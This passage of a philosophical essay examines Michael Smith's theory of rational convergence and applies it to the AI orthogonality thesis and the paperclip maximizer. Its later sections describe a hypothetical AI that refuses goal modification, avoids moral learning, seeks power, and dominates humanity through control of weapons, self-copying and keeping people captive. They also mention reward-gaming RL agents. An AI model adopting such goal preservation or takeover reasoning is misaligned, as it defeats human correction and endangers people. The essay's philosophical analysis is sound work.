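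A Humean can stipulate that an ideal agent's desires happen to harmonise with each other over time and with other people's desires. But he cannot criticise an agent who lacks the desires that produce this harmony, because his theory doesn't require agents to have any particular intrinsic desire. In the 2025 version, Smith calls this a contradiction, since ideal agents can have any intrinsic desires at all but must also have certain ones.

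Smith proposes instead that lacking the desires to help and not to interfere is itself a defect in an agent. An ideal agent wants everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and realise their desires, and she wants not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities unless that use interferes with others. Smith adds that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If one of Vera's neighbours lost the desire to leave her alone, he would still believe he had reason to leave her alone, and self-control would restore the desire. On the Humean theory he might have no such belief, in which case self-control wouldn't protect her.

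Both theories avoid non-natural facts, so Smith counts them as equally parsimonious and thinks his own is more robust. It is less clear how much robustness should count. A Stoic might say that people have reason to want only what nobody can take from them, and a Stoic ideal agent would get what she wants even among enemies. Smith can reply that she succeeds by limiting what she wants, while his 2025 paper requires an ideal agent to be able to realise her desires whatever their content. But this reply depends on his account of what agents do, as well as on robustness. Smith has also compared his theory only with an improved Humean one, and he leaves the argument that it is the best of all for another occasion.

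### A narrower convergence

If the argument works, all possible ideal agents share the desires to help and not to interfere. This convergence is still necessary, as in Smith's 1994 account, but it covers far less, because ideal agents can differ in everything else they want. Vera can keep her ideal and have a reason to dress well that Tom lacks. Smith now says that he was wrong to require non-moral reasons to be free of arbitrariness, because the arbitrariness of our other desires leaves us free to choose how to live. This brings him close to Sobel's position on non-moral reasons, though he still requires moral reasons to be free of arbitrariness.

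Smith also separates moral from non-moral reasons in a new way. In the book, moral reasons were those with a certain content, such as equal concern. Now they are the reasons people have regardless of what they happen to desire. This is awkward for the book's example of a parent on a beach who can save either their own drowning child or two drowning strangers. The reason to save people in general follows easily from the desire to help, but the special reason to save one's own child does not obviously follow from either of the shared desires. If it comes only from the parent's love, the new theory makes it a non-moral reason, and a parent without that love would lack it.

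Shinger and Shcanlon would now both have to accept reasons to help and not to interfere, but they could still disagree about a great deal. Smith imagines a scale of pains, from one so faint that it disturbs nobody to an agony that makes action impossible. Causing the agony is clearly interference, but there is no exact point at which interference begins. The weights of the reasons are vague too. Smith hopes to make them more precise through further reflective equilibrium, this time starting from the conclusions of the new argument instead of from whatever judgements people feel sure of. Where that fails, he thinks, people will have to agree on social rules.

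The Daleks remain a serious test. Smith can now say that they are poor agents, because they lack both of the required desires and their success depends on having better weapons than everyone else. He no longer has to predict that they would change their minds after enough reflection. But the Daleks might well accept that they are poor agents and carry on as before.

### Whether the ranking gives anyone a reason

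Bukoski's *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016) had already raised a related difficulty for earlier versions of the argument. Constitutivism is the view that we can derive reasons from the nature of action and agency. According to Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* (2019), the objection is that Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. A kind-ideal agent is excellent by the standards of agency, as a parasite can be excellent by the standards of parasites. A rational-ideal agent is the fully rational adviser of Smith's earlier work, whose desires determine what we have reason to do. Even if every kind-ideal agent wants to help, it does not follow that my rational adviser wants me to help, so the argument does not yet establish anything about my reasons.

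Lindeman replies that the rational adviser must have any desire that an agent needs in order to be kind-ideal. The adviser has to be well placed to judge what is desirable, so she needs all the relevant true beliefs. Without them, she could judge correctly only by luck. But if she lacked the desires that protect her own capacities, she might undermine her ability to form true beliefs, perhaps for the sake of some pleasure. If she still judged correctly, that would also be luck. The ideal that requires the beliefs therefore requires the desires too.

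This works fairly well for an agent's concern for her own capacities, although an adviser who already has all the relevant truths seems able to give good advice today even if she might ruin her mind tomorrow. Smith also needs the agent to care about everyone else's capacities. Lindeman argues that agents depend on one another, that nobody can know in advance whom she will come to depend on, and that an ideal agent must be ready for any possibility. Only an impartial desire to help and not to interfere would make her ready. But as Lindeman acknowledges in a note, people we help can later use their capacities against us. A Dalek would conclude from the same facts that it should kill anyone who might one day interfere with it.

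Bukoski also asks why a good agent should preserve itself at all, when a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman answers that even a missile's guidance system has to last until it has done its job. An agent's job is to realise intrinsic desires, such as caring for friends, and unlike hitting a target, this is never finished. So an agent's capacities have to last indefinitely. This explains why agents differ from missiles, provided that Smith is right about what agents are for. Lindeman does not defend that assumption and is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

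The 2024 version partly avoids the charge of ambiguity, because Smith now defines an ideal agent as one who robustly does what she has normative reason to do. That leaves only one ideal, and the dispute is about which theory of reasons describes it best. But a Humean can ask why a theory of reasons should be more likely to be true because its followers succeed more robustly. David Enoch, whose *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails* examines Smith's view, asks more broadly why anyone should care about the function of agency. Lindeman answers that Smith doesn't have to show that we must care about it, only that it explains reasons everyone has.

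That is a fair reply to someone who expects a reason to motivate whoever hears it, since moral reasons are supposed to apply even to agents who don't care about them. It does not help much with a Dalek who accepts that it ranks low as an agent but denies that this affects what it should do. In the 2025 paper, Smith says that reasons get their authority from the ideality of ideal agents. To answer the Dalek, he would have to explain why being a better agent gives one's desires that authority when being a better parasite does not.

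## Convergence and the orthogonality thesis, with the case of the paperclip maximizer

The Dalek that accepts its low rank as an agent and carries on resembles the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could use the atoms in people's bodies, though it has nothing against people. If all fully rational agents want the same things, as Smith argued in 1994, one might hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would drop such a goal on its own.

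### Bostrom's thesis and Smith's 1987 paper

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence offers no such assurance. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely or easy to build, and Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

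Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Full rationality in Smith's sense requires much more, including desires that form a coherent and unified whole. Bostrom illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man therefore prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

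Bostrom also cites a 1987 paper in which Smith defended the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never motivate without a separate desire. If this theory is true, it answers the objection that a very intelligent agent would form beliefs about what is good and be motivated by them. Bostrom adds that orthogonality could be true even if the Humean theory is false. For instance, an agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation from its beliefs, or a highly intelligent agent might never form such beliefs.

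The orthogonality thesis can draw on Smith's defense of the Humean theory of motivation, even though he later argued that rational desires converge. On this theory, action requires a desire as well as a belief, but that leaves open which desires an agent would have after deliberating correctly. The theory allows a paperclip maximizer to understand everything about human suffering and not care, and Smith could still call it irrational for not caring.

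### An argument from convergence to safe goals

The hope that intelligence will make machines moral can take the form of an argument:

1. All fully rational agents share certain desires.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent becomes fully rational.
3. The desires that fully rational agents share are moral ones.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent has moral desires.

This argument is a reconstruction, not one that Smith gives. His 2024 article does not mention AI, and Bostrom cites him on motivation, not on convergence. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* and Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* both defend orthogonality without discussing Smith, so applying his theory to the maximizer goes beyond what either paper does. Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that the maximizer would be safe, because its desire for paperclips might be stronger than its moral desires.

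### Could a fully rational agent want only paperclips?

Sobel, Hubin and Lenman's doubts about convergence all bear on the first premise. Suppose a maximizer has every relevant true belief and makes no mistakes in reasoning. In 1994 Smith relied mainly on the search for unity to change people's intrinsic desires, but the maximizer has only one, which is already as unified as it could be. Even if it asked why paperclips matter and staples don't, it could stand by that distinction as firmly as the Daleks stand by theirs. Smith now accepts that people can want very different things without any apparent failure of generality, coherence or unity.

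Smith also can't treat the desire for paperclips like a taste for beer. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment, describes offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that more people would die if he took it. Likewise, the maximizer would refuse to let anyone alter it to care about human welfare, because it would then make fewer paperclips. By Gibbard's test, paperclips are an ideal for the maximizer, since it wants them made even in situations where it would no longer want them.

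If even one fully rational paperclip maximizer is possible, Smith's 1994 claim that rational desires converge is false, unless every other fully rational agent would also want nothing but paperclips in its position. Sobel's objection about pain would then apply, because the mere possibility of this machine would mean that nobody has a reason to avoid a burn.

Arbital draws no such conclusion about morality. On its account, the maximizer calculates how many paperclips each action would produce and never considers what is right or justified. It therefore does not disagree with us about those questions, and its behavior is no evidence about their answers.

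### Intelligence without full rationality

A defender of orthogonality doesn't have to settle any of this, because they can grant that fully rational agents converge and deny that intelligence makes an agent fully rational. Bostrom argues this way explicitly, saying that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to understand them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws a similar distinction, describing intelligence as optimizing within a goal and wisdom as asking whether the goal is worth pursuing.

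Suppose the maximizer believes that its fully rational self would want it to spare a town, but it has no desire to do so. Smith would call it incoherent, as he does the indifferent woman on the station steps, but this incoherence would not make it produce paperclips any more slowly.

Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence", which has too many associations, but he keeps the established word. He says it sounds plausible that all the rational beings we design would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

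One of his arguments concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Engineers could connect it to an AI of human-level ability that wants paperclips. This AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to, and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Anyone who thinks superintelligence requires moral goals must say that nobody could build the oracle, or that its predictions would become unavailable to an agent with the wrong goal. The combined system might fall short of a true superintelligence, because the weaker AI has to think of the right questions, but it could be very capable without being fully rational.

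Armstrong also considers designers who want a paperclip maximizer and know that intelligent machines tend to become moral. They would try everything to stop their machine from becoming moral, so a believer in convergence has to claim that they would always fail. This is implausible as a claim about engineering. But Smith's claim is about fully rational agents, not everything that people could build, so the argument does not count against it. Armstrong deliberately sets aside moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

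Arbital distinguishes a weak form of orthogonality, on which a paperclip maximizer is one of the possible designs, from a strong form, on which it needs no special defect. If aliens paid us for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a great many, and according to Arbital there is no reason why a machine that simply wanted paperclips should be worse at it. If Smith was right in 1994 that rational desires converge, and the shared desires are moral, every paperclip maximizer has a defect of rationality. That is compatible with the weak form, and it threatens the strong form only if the defect also makes the machine worse at getting paperclips. Nothing in Smith's account of coherence implies that it would.

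### Would a superintelligence discover morality and follow it?

Moral realists have a more direct argument for the second premise. In Olle Häggström's version, as Dung reports it, if objective moral truths exist and are knowable, and if judging an act right necessarily motivates one to do it, then a superintelligence would know what is right and have some motivation to do it. These assumptions are respectable. In a 2020 survey Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement motivates. He also notes that realists are more likely than others to reject the second view, so fewer people may hold both than these figures suggest.

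*Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. A future AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But this conclusion depends largely on the AI being a genuine moral agent, and a machine could be extremely good at mathematics and engineering without being one.

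Dung replies to Häggström's argument by asking what the link between moral judgement and motivation amounts to. An amoralist might write excellent papers in ethics and give good moral advice, but have no inclination to follow it. Philosophers who think that moral judgement always motivates do not usually deny that such people could exist, only that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, it would not, on this view, have made a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

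A realist may object that a superintelligence would be able to make genuine moral judgements. But if it lacks only the motivation to act on them, it need not be any worse at predicting and planning. Smith's position makes this reply easier, because he links moral judgement to motivation only in rational people. On this view, a superintelligence could sincerely judge that killing is wrong and have no motivation to refrain, though it would be irrational in Smith's sense.

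Arbital discusses a more ambitious view it calls "universalist moral internalism", on which what is right must motivate any being that understands it. This contradicts orthogonality if a maximizer can understand what is right. Arbital lists several ways to remove the conflict. One might deny that the maximizer is intelligent, or that it truly understands rightness, even if it predicts perfectly what people will say about it. One might also insist that some flaw in its mind must make it less capable, conclude that nothing is right, or give up the universalist view. Smith's theory suggests another option, that the maximizer understands rightness and is highly capable but is practically irrational.

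A maximizer might also never reach this point. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that if moral beliefs motivate, people may prefer not to learn moral truths that would make them act against their own interests. A maximizer would have the same incentive, since learning moral truths could lead it to make fewer paperclips. If it avoided the subject, it would lack some relevant true beliefs and so not be fully rational, but it would still know all the metallurgy it needed.

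The harder objections for Dung concern how minds acquire their abilities. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung answers that it might have the ability but no motive to use it, because changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips. Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together, so that removing one would damage the other. Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it is a weaker reply here, since Railton's suggestion could apply to caring too. But Railton describes how intelligent systems might tend to develop and does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

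*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that intelligence and values are not completely separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to have values of some kind, but little reason to expect moral values, which sharks lack even though they also learn what they need to survive.

Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding certain results. Systems trained to play video games have sometimes learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. These systems were good at getting pointless rewards. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

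His reply to Müller and Cannon, like Armstrong's argument about designers and Arbital's about the pill, assumes that an agent has good reason to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. If this is correct, a maximizer could lose interest in paperclips without being instrumentally irrational. That weakens one defence of orthogonality, but it doesn't support the second premise of the argument for safe goals, because an agent that drops a goal need not replace it with a moral one.

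### Would the shared desires be moral?

Bostrom thinks that most intelligent agents, whatever their final goals, will have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because these are useful for almost anything. This instrumental convergence thesis is about means, so it differs from Smith's claim, with which it is easily confused, about what agents want for its own sake. The maximizer and a hospital builder may both want steel, but this does not give them a common purpose, and they may fight over it.

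Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that earlier philosophers used similar reasoning to reach more cheerful conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, for example, we should sometimes help others because agents with limited powers, whatever their goals, will sometimes need help themselves. Bostrom's machine may not be so limited. Sharadin also thinks Bostrom's conclusion is unsupported, because neither of the leading accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal gives the result Bostrom needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise finds no satisfactory general proof that agents tend to seek power.

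Even if agents shared a final desire, it might not be a moral one. They might all want to satisfy whatever other desires they happen to have, in which case the paperclip maximizer could share that desire and still make paperclips. Forethought also expects that an objective morality, if there is one, would strike most people as very strange, so agents who converged on it might not want what their designers had hoped for.

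### What a failure of convergence leaves open

Even if fully rational agents can disagree, it doesn't follow that they can want anything. Suppose Shinger the utilitarian and Shcanlon the contractualist are both fully rational. Smith's 1994 claim would be false, but neither of them wants to turn people into paperclips, and perhaps no fully rational agent could want to.

Armstrong makes a related distinction between two claims about superintelligences designed by humans. "Convergence" is the claim that all of them would have one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals none of them could have, which would be enough to contradict orthogonality. Likewise, full rationality could rule out a great many desires even if Smith is wrong that rational desires converge.

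Forethought explains why people who reflect carefully might still disagree if there are no objective moral truths. They have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views. Even two people who both became utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. This is a good reason to expect rational agents to differ, but it doesn't establish how much they could differ. Showing that a fully rational agent could want only paperclips requires a further argument, such as that a single desire is already coherent and unified.

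Building a paperclip maximizer would show that great intelligence can go with a pointless goal. It would not settle whether rational desires converge, because Smith could say that the machine was not fully rational, and his critics would have to argue that it was.

### An agent that can dominate everyone

Smith's 2024 theory is compatible with an intelligent paperclip maximizer. He ranks agents by how robustly they do what they have normative reason to do, so an excellent planner can rank well below the ideal. He also thinks that an agent has normative reasons only if it can believe that it is open to criticism for ignoring them. A maximizer that thinks only about paperclip production might be unable to believe this, and so have no normative reasons, despite its intelligence. If it has the necessary concepts, it has reasons to help people and not to interfere with them, but it ignores those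 reasons.

The maximizer may be less vulnerable to others than Smith's argument requires. The Humean's ideal agent could protect itself from others by dominating them. Smith objects that this protection is not secure, because in nearby possible worlds the agent lacks the power to dominate others and they get in its way.

This is persuasive for a human being. But suppose the maximizer controls every power station and weapon, keeps copies of itself in many places, and has a goal that never changes, so it has no conflict with its later self. The possible worlds in which a rival defeats it may be very remote. Smith's ideal agent, who relies on her neighbours' good desires and self-control, may be in danger if a neighbour loses both.

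Smith could reply that an ideal agent must also succeed in circumstances she is not in but could be in, and that the maximizer would fail if it began with less power. But his own ideal agent would also fail among Daleks. He avoids this problem by making the company of other ideal agents part of the ideal, and a Humean may ask why good neighbours are a legitimate part of it when overwhelming power is not. Smith's best answer is probably that every agent could be a good neighbour, whereas at most one could dominate all the others. This is a reason to prefer his ideal as a standard for agents in general, but it does not show that the dominant agent would act more successfully if it cared about everyone else.

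The maximizer currently needs nothing from us. Lindeman would object that it might need us one day. But the maximizer could prepare for that without wanting anyone to flourish, either by keeping some people alive in captivity or by building machines to do whatever people might have done for it.
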